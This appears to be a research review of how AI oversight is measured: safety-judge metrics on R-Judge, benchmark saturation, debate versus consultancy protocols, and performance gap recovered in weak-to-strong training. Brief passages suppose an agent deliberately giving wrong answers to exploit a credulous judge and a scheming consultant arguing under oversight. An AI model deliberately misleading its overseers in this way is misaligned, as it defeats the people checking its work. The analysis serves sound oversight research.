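Specificity is a poor choice because its low correlation with capability comes from differences in how readily models answer "unsafe". Balanced accuracy is the average of specificity and recall, the share of unsafe records that a model flags as unsafe. Recall had a correlation of 0.40 with MMLU and specificity 0.16, yet their average reached 0.71. This can happen when one tends to fall as the other rises, as it does here, because answering "unsafe" more readily raises recall and lowers specificity. Llama-3.1-8B recognised only 4% of harmless records,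 and its balanced accuracy of 0.52 implies that it flagged practically all of the unsafe ones. GPT-4.1-nano recognised 79% of harmless records, but its balanced accuracy of 0.59 implies that it flagged only about 39% of the unsafe ones.

Specificity therefore depends heavily on how readily a model flags records as unsafe, which seems to have little to do with its capability. Averaging cancels much of the effect of that tendency and leaves something closer to discrimination, the ability to tell unsafe records from harmless ones. Discrimination is what an overseer needs, and it is the part that correlates with capability in this panel.

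R-Judge's official metric has a different fault. F1 is the harmonic mean of recall and precision, where precision is the share of flagged records that really are unsafe. A judge that answers "unsafe" every time has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the share of unsafe records in the set, which is 52.7%. Its F1 is therefore

2 × 0.527 / (1 + 0.527) = 0.690

This beats five of the 21 models that Wang and colleagues scored, all of which did better than chance at telling the records apart. o3-mini had a balanced accuracy of 0.76 and an F1 of 0.702, but the F1 for Llama-3.1-8B, which flagged nearly everything, also works out to about 0.70.

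A metric can correlate highly with capability and still reward a judge that has learned nothing about the cases before it. On R-Judge, F1 had a correlation of 0.76 with MMLU, higher than that of balanced accuracy, even though a judge that cannot discriminate between cases at all can get a respectable F1 score. Ren and colleagues also say that a low correlation does not guarantee a benchmark's quality.

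### Saturated tests and narrow ranges

A benchmark saturates when the best models score too close to its ceiling to be told apart. GPQA Diamond, the subset that most developers report, has 198 questions with four options each. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), GPT-4 scored 39% on it when the benchmark came out, against 25% for guessing. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) fitted a growth curve to the best scores up to 2025, and the curve levels off at 92%, compared with 94% for MMLU.

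A score of 92% on GPQA's 198 questions has a standard error of about 1.9 points. Two models that score 90% and 92% are four questions apart, so their order could easily be luck. The Spearman correlation uses only the models' order, so GPQA's correlation with capability would fall in a panel of models with scores this close. GPQA would then look less like a capability benchmark, even though its questions had not changed.

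*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* defines an index for this. As *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) sets it out, the index is

S = exp(−*R*²)

where *R* is the gap between the top models' scores (usually the top five) divided by the standard error of that gap. If the gap is twice its standard error, S is 0.02, which counts as low saturation. If the gap is half its standard error, S is 0.78, which counts as high. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) found that a benchmark's age and the size of its test set had the most consistent effects on saturation. Older benchmarks are more likely to be saturated, which is a problem for oversight research that keeps using the same question sets in order to compare results over time.

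Safety scores can hit a ceiling too. When Wang and colleagues tested resistance to jailbreaks with a single role-play prompt, 11 of 22 models refused every request. After adjusting for capability, they found a correlation of 0.50 between this score and safety on AgentHarm. When they averaged over three jailbreak prompts instead, no model was at the ceiling and the correlation rose to 0.72, so the ceiling had hidden part of a real relationship. The 0.72 is uncertain, with an interval from 0.17 to 0.97, and the agreement is unsurprising because both tests measure whether a model goes along with harmful requests.

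Even without a ceiling, a panel of similar models lowers the correlation. Suppose a metric and capability correlate at *r* in a broad panel, and a researcher uses a narrower one in which the spread (standard deviation) of capability is only a fraction *u* as large. If the relationship is linear with even scatter, the expected correlation becomes

*r* *u* / √(1 − *r*² + *r*²*u*²)

If a metric's correlation with capability is *r* = 0.8, halving the spread of capability among the models lowers it to 0.55, and quartering the spread lowers it to 0.32. The metric has not changed, but 0.32 is below Ren and colleagues' cutoff for a low correlation. Their panel was very broad, from a Qwen model with half a billion parameters up to Mixtral 8x22B. Most oversight experiments use a handful of models from one or two generations, so a low correlation in one of them would be weak evidence that the metric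 measures something other than capability.

### Which capability, and which safety?

The capability score depends on the benchmarks used to compute it. Balanced accuracy on R-Judge correlated much more strongly with MMLU than with GPQA, so using one benchmark instead of the other would have changed how much that accuracy appeared to depend on capability.

A single capability score also leaves out some capabilities. When Epoch AI extracted the general component from its benchmark data, it also found a smaller second component, which the author called "Claudiness" because Claude models scored highest on it. GPT-5 scored lowest. The component gives positive weight to tests of computer use and office tasks, and negative weight to video understanding and very hard mathematics. It is only borderline distinguishable from noise. If it is real, a metric that tracked it would measure a capability but,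 by construction, have almost no correlation with general capability. This could matter for oversight of agents, where a judge may need exactly the skills that this component weights positively.

Test format may also add to the correlation. Desai and colleagues found that some benchmarks that shared design features, such as task structure or scoring format, correlated more strongly with each other than with benchmarks meant to measure the same concept. GPQA and several of the tests behind Ren and colleagues' capability score are multiple-choice, so skill at answering multiple-choice questions might explain some of the correlation between them.

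The safety side of the correlation has the same problem. For *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) collected responses from 192 models on eight safety benchmarks. Item response theory uses the pattern of right and wrong answers to estimate a difficulty for each question and an ability for each model, with the same kind of S-shaped curve as the Epoch Capabilities Index. If there were one general safety ability, a single factor should have described the models well, but it fitted poorly and explained only 47% of the variance. Three factors, which the researchers named refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, explained 77%.

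Some of the benchmarks are negatively correlated with each other. Two tests of whether models refuse harmful requests had a correlation of 0.89 with each other, but correlations between −0.67 and −0.77 with a test of whether models answer harmless requests that look harmful. A model that refuses more requests of every kind scores higher on the first two tests and lower on the third. Averaging these benchmarks into an overall safety score could hide a correlation with capability, even though averaging two opposed scores on R-Judge revealed one.

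### Is a positive correlation a defect at all?

A more basic objection is that oversight ought to improve as models do. *The Sweet Lesson*, a post subtitled "AI Safety Should Scale With Compute", argues that a longer and deeper debate between AI assistants should make people more confident that they are encouraging honesty. That argument is about compute used to run the debate, not to train a better model, but the reasoning extends to better models because a protocol that worked only with weak agents would be no use for supervising strong ones.

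Ren and colleagues start from the same premise and draw a nearly opposite conclusion. Both sides appeal to the "bitter lesson", AI researcher Rich Sutton's observation that methods that use growing computing power eventually overtake those that don't. In their post on it, adamk and colleagues argue that safety properties which improve with capability "can be left to capabilities researchers". If judge accuracy rises by ten points because a better model came out, oversight researchers don't deserve credit for the increase.

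The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different quantities. Suppose judges from three generations of models score 55%, 65% and 75% unaided. With protocol A they score 60%, 70% and 80%, and with protocol B they score 60%, 75% and 90%. In all three cases, judge accuracy rises with capability, and the rank correlation across these three generations is exactly 1. But protocol A adds five points in every generation, while protocol B adds five, then ten, then fifteen. The objection concerns protocols like B, whose inventors can fairly take credit for its growing advantage because the models alone would not have produced it. The correlation between judge accuracy and capability can't distinguish B from A, or either from having no protocol.

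The advice to leave such properties to capabilities researchers also assumes that the properties will improve without targeted work. For oversight, this depends on the judge, because model judges get better with each generation and human judges don't. A more capable agent may give the same human more helpful arguments, or it may only become more convincing when it is wrong. A correlation across model judges is therefore weak evidence that human supervision will improve as models become more capable.

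Ren and colleagues doubt that a norm of comparing protocols on the same models would last. They argue that once a metric becomes popular, there will be strong pressure to improve it in the easiest way, by using a better model. They point to several incentives: companies want to look responsible, researchers want grants from funders who care about safety, and work from well-known safety teams tends to count as safety work by default. In contrast to their example of corrupted-image research, they mention that holding the model constant is still common in research on detecting inputs unlike anything in a model's training data.

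The objection shows that a high correlation with capability shouldn't count against a protocol. A team that chose between A and B by picking the lower correlation would have no reason to prefer B, and with noisier data it might well pick A. But the objection doesn't make judge accuracy a good measure of progress from one paper to the next, because accuracy would have risen without any protocol. Ren and colleagues reply with a prediction about how researchers behave, and the evidence for it is thin, since one norm eroded and another held. If they are right, the risk is greatest when a paper combines a new protocol with a new generation of models, and those are the results people most like to quote.

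## Does judge accuracy rise because oversight works or because the models are better?

People overseeing an AI model at work usually have to decide whether to accept an answer the model chose itself. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that this has the structure of consultancy. In this setup, judge accuracy depends on both how often the model is right and how well the judge checks its answers.

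### When the agent picks its own answer

Suppose every question has two options. Let *q* be the share of questions on which the agent picks the right one, *a* the share of right answers that the judge accepts, and *r* the share of wrong answers that the judge rejects. Rejecting the wrong option leaves only the right one, so

judge accuracy = *q* *a* + (1 − *q*) *r*

A judge who accepts everything has *a* = 1 and *r* = 0, so judge accuracy equals *q*. If a new model raises *q* from 80% to 95%, judge accuracy rises by 15 points, even though the judge doesn't check any answers.

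The table compares this judge with two others who do check. All the figures are invented.

| Judge | Right answers accepted (*a*) | Wrong answers rejected (*r*) | Accuracy if the agent is right 80% of the time | Accuracy if the agent is right 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 100% | 0% | 80% | 95% |
| Checks a little | 90% | 60% | 84% | 88.5% |
| Equally good on both | 85% | 85% | 85% | 85% |

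With the weaker agent, the judge who is best at telling right answers from wrong ones has the highest accuracy. With the stronger agent, the same judges rank in exactly the reverse order. Each extra point of *q* adds *a* − *r* points to judge accuracy, so the metric depends most on the agent's ability when the judge is most credulous.

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues call the judge who accepts everything "OpenTrust". They argue that because current models are mostly truthful, OpenTrust would beat any oversight protocol that has a weak judge and a strong agent. That is slightly too strong. A judge who checks does better than OpenTrust whenever

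(1 − *q*) *r* > *q* (1 − *a*)

that is, whenever the judge catches more wrong answers than it throws out right ones. The judge in the middle row manages this until the agent is right about 86% of the time. The participants in the experiment by Bowman and colleagues managed it too, and substantially outperformed the model alone. But that model was unreliable, which left them errors to catch.

OpenTrust offers no protection if the agent stops trying to be right. If the agent started picking the wrong answer on half the questions, OpenTrust's accuracy would fall to 50%, while the judge in the bottom row would stay at 85%, assuming deliberate errors are as easy to spot as honest ones. Training an agent with OpenTrust would not help either, because the agent would get the same reward for a wrong answer as for a right one.

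In practice, *a* and *r* will probably change as agents improve. Kenton and colleagues found that judges were worse at rejecting a wrong answer when the consultant had chosen it than when the researchers had assigned it. They suspect this is because the questions a strong model gets wrong are harder than average. If so, the mistakes that remain as agents improve will be harder to catch, even though there are fewer of them.

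### How capability gets into the score

The agent's correctness is one of three ways capability can raise judge accuracy. Another is the judge's own knowledge, since a judge who already knows the answer will do well under almost any protocol. In Kenton and colleagues' experiments, judges ranked roughly in line with the models' reported capabilities.

The remaining way a more capable agent can raise judge accuracy is by finding better evidence and explaining it more clearly to the judge. Oversight protocols are supposed to work this way, so a gain from better information is not a flaw in the metric, but that gain can still come from a new model rather than a new protocol.

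Experimenters can block the other two routes. If they assign the agent the right answer half the time and the wrong answer otherwise, *q* is fixed at 0.5 and judge accuracy becomes (*a* + *r*)/2, the judge's balanced accuracy. A better agent then gains nothing by knowing the answer. If they also hide a text that the judge would need, the judge's own knowledge helps little.

Assigning answers works only if the model argues in earnest for the answer it gets. Khan and colleagues found that models trained to be honest often conceded when they had to defend a wrong answer. If a model conceded every time it was assigned a wrong answer, judge accuracy would be 100%, but the protocol would be useless on questions whose answers nobody knew. Khan and colleagues therefore tuned their prompts to make debaters more persuasive on both sides, rather than to raise judge accuracy.

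Some theoretical work assumes a link between judge accuracy and model capability. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) models each consultant's accuracy as increasing with its capability, and assumes that the judge nearly always accepts an answer when both consultants agree on it. On questions where the consultants agree, the judge is close to OpenTrust and about as accurate as they are.

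### What the baselines control for

To attribute a gain to a protocol, researchers need to know how the judge would have done without it. The usual comparisons leave different explanations open:

| Baseline | What it controls for | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | What the judge already knows | If the text is hidden, the judge is guessing, so almost any information helps |
| Consultancy with assigned answers | Help from a strong model, with the agent's correctness fixed | The judge hears only the wrong side half the time |
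| Open consultancy, where the agent chooses its answer | Help from a strong model that may argue for what it believes | The score depends on how often current models are right and honest |
| Judge with direct access to the text | How well the judge could do with all the information | It sets a ceiling, and exists only where there is a text to hand over |

An experimenter can also measure the judge's knowledge within the same session. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) did this in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* by asking judges for an answer before and after the debate.

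The main dispute is about consultancy with assigned answers, the baseline in most debate papers. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues argue that beating it mostly shows that hearing both sides is better than hearing only the wrong side half the time. Kenton and colleagues concede that it is probably a weak baseline, but they use it to simulate a worst case of training on human feedback, in which raters can't tell right answers from wrong ones.

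Another possible control is "double consultancy", where the judge reads a separate case for each answer but the two consultants never respond to each other. Judges must be more accurate with debate than with double consultancy before the gain can be attributed to the exchange between debaters. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports that earlier researchers who tried double consultancy found it to be their strongest baseline. Other studies, such as *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, instead use a version of consultancy in which the consultant is not forced to argue for a false answer.

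In *Open consultancy*, Roger (2024) proposed letting the consultant choose its side and training it to be as convincing as possible. If the truth is easier to argue for than a falsehood, even a scheming consultant should learn to argue for the truth. Users could then take its choice of side as the answer. Roger thinks debate researchers should check that their protocols improve on open consultancy.

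In the comments on the post, one reader doubted that truth has this advantage when a non-expert hears only one side. The reader could write plausible arguments both that √3 is rational and that it is irrational, and a judge who saw only one might accept it, whichever it was. In another reply, someone defended the even split between right and wrong answers. Reviewers may stop paying attention once a model is mostly right, and having them focus on likely errors would push the mix back towards 50/50.

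In a forum discussion of Kenton and colleagues' paper, Roger and the team also disagreed about what to score. Roger accepted that trusting an honest consultant would give "just QA accuracy", meaning the agent's accuracy when it answers questions by itself. The team replied that they score the judge's answer because they want to know what feedback the consultant would get in training. Both numbers are useful, and judge accuracy is hard to interpret without the agent's own accuracy.

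### Khan and colleagues: gains from a hidden text

The best-known positive results come from experiments that hide a text from the judge. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), human judges were right 84% of the time after debates between people and 74% after consultancy with a person. When AI models replaced the human debaters and consultants, judges were right 78% of the time after debate and 80% after consultancy, so debate had no detectable advantage. Debate's benefit evidently depended on who was debating. The judges thought the AI debaters were much worse than the human ones at engaging with their opponents' arguments.

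Khan and colleagues got a positive result with AI debaters a few months later. Their main debater was GPT-4-Turbo, now long superseded. They used best-of-16 sampling, in which the model wrote 16 versions of each argument and another model picked the most persuasive. They chose questions that every reader with unlimited time answered correctly but fewer than half of readers got right after 45 seconds with the text. Debates and consultancies both ran for three rounds with a limit of 900 words in total, so any advantage for debate could not come simply from giving the judge more to read.

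The model judge scored 48% without help, which is about chance, so its prior knowledge can't explain the rise to 76% with debate. Because the researchers assigned the answers, the agent's correctness can't explain it either. The gain must have come from what the judge learned in the debate. A judge that could read the story scored 92.5%, so debate closed roughly 60% of the gap between no help and the full text.

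Much of what the judge learned came from the quotations. Khan and colleagues also ran a version in which debaters could present only quotations from the story, which a tool checked. Judges were most accurate with quotations alone, less accurate with quotations and arguments together, and least accurate with arguments alone. The arguments apparently gave the debater on the wrong side more room to mislead. Kenton and colleagues note that a tool for checking quotations may be an unrealistic aid for people overseeing superhuman AI.

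This makes the agent's skill at finding evidence important. Human judges got 12% of debates and 22% of consultancies wrong, and Khan and colleagues read those transcripts. In 67% of the failed debates, the debater on the correct side had used its evidence poorly, usually by choosing the wrong quotations. A better model would probably choose better quotations and so raise judge accuracy under the same protocol.

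Results also depended on how capable the judge was. GPT-4-Turbo was the most accurate model judge at every level of debater skill, and stronger judges closed more of the gap with debate but less of it with consultancy. Even when the story is hidden, a judge that reads arguments more carefully has an advantage. Comparing debate with consultancy for one judge controls for that judge's knowledge, but the size of the gain may therefore differ for another judge.

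### Kenton and colleagues: mixed results without a hidden text

Khan and colleagues found no comparable benefit when the judge had all the information the debaters had. With GPT-4 as both debater and judge, debate did worse than asking the model directly on nine of ten datasets. GPT-4 debaters did not help a weaker Claude 2 judge on MMLU either. Khan and colleagues suspected that the judge was too weak to use the arguments.

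Kenton and colleagues tested this more widely, with four judges and 128 questions from each of nine datasets. Debate beat consultancy on every task when the consultant was assigned an answer to defend. On tasks where the judge couldn't see the source text, debate also beat the judge alone, except when the judge was Gemma 7B, the weakest of the four. But every judge did better with direct access to the text than with debate.

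For text-only questions with nothing hidden, the comparison between debate and the judge alone was much less clear:

| Judge | Debate compared with the judge alone |
|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better (*p* = 0.037) |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | No significant difference (*p* = 0.1) |
| Gemini Pro 1.5, the same model as the debaters | Worse |

Kenton and colleagues consider GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro 1.0 the most relevant judges, because both are weaker than the debaters but can follow a debate. They conclude that debate helps these judges slightly or not at all. The gain for GPT-3.5 is the only significant one among four comparisons, so it is not strong evidence by itself.

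The likely bottleneck here was the judge's reasoning, unlike in the hidden-text experiment. Kenton and colleagues read 12 failed debates on a set of logic puzzles and traced 11 to logical errors by the judge. The debater on the correct side had often pointed out the flaw in its opponent's argument, but the judge failed to use this. A more capable judge might have been more accurate on the same debates, without any change to the debaters or the protocol.

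Kenton and colleagues also tested open consultancy. The consultant chose the right answer on 88% of questions with a hidden text, 84% of text-only questions without one and 71% of questions with images. OpenTrust would have got the same scores. Judges were about equally convinced by the consultant whether it was right or wrong, so their accuracy came mostly from how often the consultant was right.

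In an "open debate", one debater chooses its answer and the other has to argue for the alternative. Judges caught many more of the agent's errors in this format than in open consultancy, but they also rejected more of its right answers. On the questions with a hidden text, judges were more accurate overall in open consultancy.

As an invented example, suppose the agent is right on 88 of 100 questions. With open consultancy, the judge accepts 90% of the right answers and rejects 10% of the wrong ones, for an accuracy of about 80%. With open debate, the judge accepts 80% of the right answers and rejects 50% of the wrong ones, for an accuracy of about 76%. Accuracy is four points higher with open consultancy, even though the judge catches only about one of the agent's 12 errors, compared with six in debate.

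Assigning the consultant's answers at random would reverse this ranking. Judge accuracy would fall towards 50% under consultancy but stay at about 76% under debate, where the judge already sees a case for both answers. The choice of baseline can therefore determine which protocol looks better. Kenton and colleagues argue that catching the stronger model's errors is perhaps what matters most for training, but catching them adds little to judge accuracy when the model rarely makes any.

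### Do more persuasive debaters make judges more accurate?

Khan and colleagues' most encouraging result for the future of debate was that judges were more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive. They measured persuasiveness with Elo ratings, which chess players use. If two debaters have ratings *E*₁ and *E*₂, the expected share of debates that the first one wins is

1 / (1 + 10^((*E*₂ − *E*₁)/400))

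Khan and colleagues rated 20 debaters in a tournament. The ratings depend only on which side the judge picks, averaged over both ways of assigning the answers to the debaters, so calculating them doesn't require knowing the correct answers. A debater rated 200 points above its opponent should win about 76% of the time. Khan and colleagues then had copies of each debater argue against each other on new questions, and judge accuracy rose with the debaters' rating.

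An optimist could read this as evidence that debate will keep working as models improve, because greater skill helps debaters arguing for the truth more than those arguing for falsehood. A sceptic could reply that persuasiveness is a proxy for general capability. The 20 debaters were variants of only four base models, and the base model was the strongest predictor of persuasiveness. GPT-3.5 variants took the bottom five places in the GPT-4-Turbo judge's ranking.

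Two findings support the view that judge accuracy rises because oversight works. First, more persuasive consultants made judges less accurate, so a more skilful agent does not raise judge accuracy under every protocol. Second, with the same underlying model (GPT-4-Turbo or Claude 2.1), judges were more accurate when best-of-N sampling had made the debater more persuasive, though the sampling used more computing power.

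The second finding doesn't generalise very well. When a model other than the judge picked the best arguments, accuracy rose less clearly with the number of samples. Kenton and colleagues found that best-of-4 sampling raised Gemini Pro 1.5's rating but did not significantly raise judge accuracy. Across their five debaters, higher-rated debaters were associated with higher judge accuracy on tasks with a hidden text, but on the other tasks the debaters differed little in rating or judge accuracy.

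The evidence from human judges is also mixed. Khan and colleagues' main debater, based on GPT-4-Turbo, was rated 141 for persuasiveness. They also tested two less persuasive debaters, a Claude 2.1 variant rated 79 and a GPT-3.5 variant rated −60. People were less accurate with both than with the main debater, although the questions were different. But their results with the two weaker debaters were very similar, despite the 139-point gap. The ratings came from model judges, and people may be persuaded by different things.

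Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues reproduced the trend with five agents and one judge on 100 school mathematics questions. They scored how much better an agent does when arguing for the truth than for a falsehood. The score rose with the agents' persuasiveness in debate, but it also did so when the judge read a single argument with no opponent. The experiment is small, but it suggests that at least some of the trend may not come from debate.

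The two explanations are partly compatible. When the judge stays the same, debaters are assigned their answers, and the judge can't see the story, a better debater can raise judge accuracy only through what it tells the judge. If that helps the judge find the true answer, it is a good sign for debate, but judge accuracy is still correlated with the debater's capability.

To separate the effect of persuasiveness from that of general capability, researchers would need many base models with independently measured capability, each in several versions that differ in persuasiveness. If judge accuracy rose with persuasiveness among versions of the same model, general capability could not be the whole explanation. If accuracy differed only between base models, persuasiveness would probably be a proxy for capability. Khan and colleagues' tournament includes a few useful comparisons. For example, Claude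 2.1 with best-of-16 sampling ranked above GPT-4-Turbo with a single sample for all three model judges. But four base models are too few to estimate the two effects separately.

A second experiment would test whether the exchange between debaters matters. The same agents would supply evidence without debating, either through double consultancy or by giving the judge only quotations. If debate's lead over these controls grew as the agents became more capable, debating would be helping them make better use of their ability. If all the scores rose together, better agents would just be giving the judge better evidence. Khan and colleagues ran the quotations-only version with only one debater, GPT-4-Turbo with best-of-16 sampling, so their data can't show how the lead changes with capability.

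## Does performance gap recovered remove the effect of model capability?

Unlike judge accuracy, performance gap recovered (PGR) partly corrects for how capable the models are. It places the strong student's score on a scale from the weak teacher's score (0) to the strong ceiling (1). A better student usually has a higher ceiling too, so being better at the task isn't enough to raise its PGR. But PGR doesn't account for what the student could already do before it was trained on weak labels.

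### What the rescaling removes and what it leaves

Performance gap recovered (PGR) is (*S* − *W*) / (*C* − *W*), where *W* is the teacher's score, *S* is the student's and *C* is the strong ceiling. If the teacher scores 60%, the student 74% and the ceiling 80%, PGR is 14/20 = 0.70. On a harder test that takes ten points off all three scores, PGR is still 0.70. If a test compresses all three scores by the same factor, the factor cancels. PGR therefore removes the overall level of the scores, which is useful when a study covers many datasets. Burns and colleagues, for example, report a median PGR over 22 language datasets of varying difficulty.

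Now suppose the researchers prompt the same student without giving it any weak labels, and it scores 72%. Its PGR is already 12/20 = 0.60, and it has not had a teacher. The weak labels added only two points. With this untrained score *U* as the floor, recovery is

(*S* − *U*) / (*C* − *U*) = (74 − 72) / (80 − 72) = 0.25

The two measures are linked. If *u* is the PGR of the untrained student and *r* is the recovery above the student's own floor, then

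PGR = *u* + (1 − *u*) *r*

which here is 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.25 = 0.70. Suppose weak labels always recover a quarter of what the student has left to gain, so *r* stays at 0.25. A student that starts level with its teacher (*u* = 0) gets a PGR of 0.25, and one that starts nine-tenths of the way to the ceiling gets 0.925. PGR nearly quadruples, although the supervision is no better.

### The untrained student as the floor

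Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, used the untrained student as the floor because, in their experiments, a strong model with no training greatly outperformed a weaker model with training. They trained models on easy questions with correct labels and tested them on hard ones. The ceiling was the same model trained on hard questions. Llama-2-70B usually recovered between 70% and 100% of the gap between its floor and ceiling.

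Recovery on college-level science questions was near 100% for Llama-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, so it did not rise with size. This is weak evidence that measuring recovery from the student's own floor removes the effect of capability, because a score near 100% has little room to rise. The labels were also correct, so the percentages don't apply to weak-to-strong training.

Burns and colleagues also measured untrained students but left their scores out of the PGR formula. On seven language tasks, prompting without examples worked poorly for most model sizes but far better for the largest. With five correctly labelled examples in the prompt, the largest models were competitive with fine-tuned ones on many tasks. Part of a large student's PGR on language tasks may therefore come from knowledge that a prompt would have brought out. The size of that part is unclear because the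 paper doesn't report recovery above the untrained score.

On chess puzzles, some strong students did worse after training on a much weaker teacher's labels than before. If such a student still beats its teacher, its PGR is positive even though the weak labels made it worse.

*Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2026) gives a clear example of such a loss. It scored models by how often their answers beat a reference model's on two tests of instruction-following. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen student averaged 35.2% before any weak training. After plain fine-tuning on answers from a 3-billion-parameter teacher, it averaged 23.4%, about the same as the teacher. A PGR calculated from these scores would be close to zero, which normally means that the student gained nothing over its teacher, but the training lowered the student's score by about 12 points.

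The untrained floor has its own weakness because it depends on the prompt. *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning* (2024) found that Llama2-70B did poorly on two sets of mathematics problems when the prompt included no examples, and took this as a sign that the model's abilities were not yet fully realised. On such tasks, weak labels may bring out ability that a simple prompt does not. But a badly written prompt also lowers the floor and makes the training look more effective, so *U* is at best a lower bound on what the student already knows.

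### PGR and model size

Burns and colleagues trained models from the GPT-4 family whose pretraining compute spanned seven orders of magnitude. With plain training on weak labels, PGR followed a different pattern on each kind of task:

| Task | With a larger teacher | With a larger student | Size of PGR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language datasets | Rises | Rises | Above 20% even with very weak teachers, often above 50% for the largest students |
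| Chess puzzles | Rises | Falls | Near zero with the smallest teachers, up to 40% or more when the two models are close in size |
| Predicting which chatbot reply people prefer | No trend reported | Little or no rise | About 10%, almost never above 20% |

The correlation between PGR and student size therefore changes sign across tasks. If PGR measured only general capability, it should have risen with student size on chess puzzles too. However, these trends come from one family of models, and nobody has tested them against a capability score.

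The chess result led Burns and colleagues to try bootstrapping, in which a small model labels data for a slightly larger one, which then labels data for the next. Bootstrapping raised PGR on chess, where small steps worked better than large ones, but it helped only slightly on language tasks and not at all on chatbot replies.

The same paper includes a small experiment with image classifiers. The teacher was AlexNet, an old image model, and the students were two newer models trained on unlabeled images.

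| Student | Teacher's score | Student's score | Strong ceiling | Points gained over teacher | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO ResNet-50 | 56.6% | 60.7% | 63.7% | 4.1 | 57.8% |
| DINO ViT-B/8 | 56.6% | 64.2% | 74.9% | 7.6 | 41.5% |

The stronger student finished with the higher score and gained more points, but its PGR was lower because its ceiling was 11 points higher. By PGR, the weak labels worked better on the weaker student because they brought out a larger share of its ability, but someone who wants the most accurate classifier would still prefer the stronger one.

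*Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* shows what happens when only the teacher changes. The student was Qwen-14B throughout, and the teachers were GPT-2 and the more capable Qwen-1.8B. These are the results for plain fine-tuning:

| Dataset | Strong ceiling | GPT-2 teacher → student | PGR | Qwen-1.8B teacher → student | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ (science) | 93.4% | 64.7% → 77.9% | 46.0% | 83.8% → 88.1% | 44.8% |
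| BoolQ (yes/no questions) | 89.9% | 64.9% → 65.9% | 3.9% | 78.9% → 80.9% | 17.6% |
| CosmosQA (commonsense reading) | 89.7% | 67.2% → 72.0% | 21.4% | 79.1% → 81.4% | 21.2% |

The better teacher raised the student's accuracy on all three datasets. It raised PGR on BoolQ but hardly changed it on the other two, so the pattern Burns and colleagues found for teachers doesn't hold everywhere either.

More recent evidence on size comes from *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization*, which introduced contrastive training. This method uses versions of a weak teacher from before and after preference training, and generates text by favouring the words that the training made more likely. The student then learns from that text. For the Qwen student, this raised the average win rate from 35.2% to 52.7%.

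The paper measures improvement over the untrained student, which avoids the problem with PGR's floor. A 7-billion-parameter student improved more with a 7-billion-parameter teacher than with a 1.5-billion-parameter one. A 7-billion student with a 3-billion teacher also improved more than a 3-billion student with a 1.5-billion teacher. The paper attributes this to the larger student, although the teacher was larger too. If both effects are real, then when developers build ever larger students and the teacher stays the same, as it would with human supervisors, the student's size would increase improvement while the widening gap between student and teacher would reduce it.

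The direction can even depend on how researchers score the same student. *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026) studied small teachers during pretraining, when the student learns to predict text. Every smaller teacher made the largest student, which had 8 billion parameters, worse at predicting text like its training data. Small teachers still generally improved prediction of other kinds of text and accuracy on later tasks.

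### Small gaps make PGR unreliable

PGR divides by *C* − *W*, so errors in the scores grow as the gap between teacher and ceiling shrinks. If the three scores have independent errors of the same size *s*, the standard error of PGR is roughly

(*s* / (*C* − *W*)) × √(1 + PGR² + (1 − PGR)²)

On a test of 1,000 questions, an accuracy of 74% has a standard error of about 1.4 points. With a true PGR of 0.70, the square root is 1.26, which gives:

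| Gap between teacher and ceiling | Standard error of PGR | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 0.09 | 0.53 to 0.87 |
| 10 points | 0.17 | 0.36 to 1.04 |
| 5 points | 0.35 | 0.02 to 1.38 |

The errors partly cancel if all three models answer the same questions, but differences between training runs add more error. With a five-point gap, researchers can hardly use a single experiment of this size to distinguish a useless teacher from a perfect one.

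Published error bars on PGR can leave out the uncertainty in the teacher and ceiling scores. *Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong from Text Classification to Generation* (2024) reports a student accuracy of 0.775 ± 0.009, with a teacher at 0.685 and a ceiling of 0.898. It gives PGR as 0.421 ± 0.042, where 0.042 is the student's error of 0.009 divided by the 0.213 gap between teacher and ceiling. This treats the teacher and ceiling scores as exact. If they were as uncertain as the student's, the error in PGR would be about 0.052. The difference is modest here, but with a gap of 0.05, the student's error alone would give PGR an error of ± 0.18.

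PGR becomes more sensitive to small changes in the student's accuracy as teachers improve on a dataset whose ceiling is already high. In the SciQ results above, a one-point change in the student's accuracy moves PGR by 3.5 percentage points with GPT-2 as teacher, and by 10.4 with Qwen-1.8B.

Models can also score above the strong ceiling. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026), students trained with the best weak-to-strong method slightly outperformed the same model trained on correct labels, by 0.11 points on average, when the test data resembled the training data. The teacher can also beat the ceiling, and *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024) treats PGR as invalid in that case. If the teacher scores 80%, the ceiling is 78% and the student scores 82%, PGR is −1 even though the student beat both.

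### Correlations that come from the arithmetic

Testing whether PGR correlates with capability requires a measure of capability, and the most readily available ones are the scores already in the PGR formula. Using them produces a correlation even where no real relationship exists.

Imagine a panel in which every teacher truly scores 60%, every student 74% and every ceiling is 80%. The measured scores differ only by chance, with independent errors that are equally large and small compared with the gap. PGR would then have these correlations across the panel:

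- with the measured ceiling, −0.56
- with the teacher's measured score, −0.24
- with the student's measured score after weak training, +0.80

The models don't differ, so the correlations come entirely from the shared terms. If the researcher measures capability by the ceiling score, random error that raises the ceiling makes the model look more capable and lowers its PGR, which produces a negative correlation. If the researcher uses the student's score instead, random error that raises it also raises PGR, and the correlation is positive.

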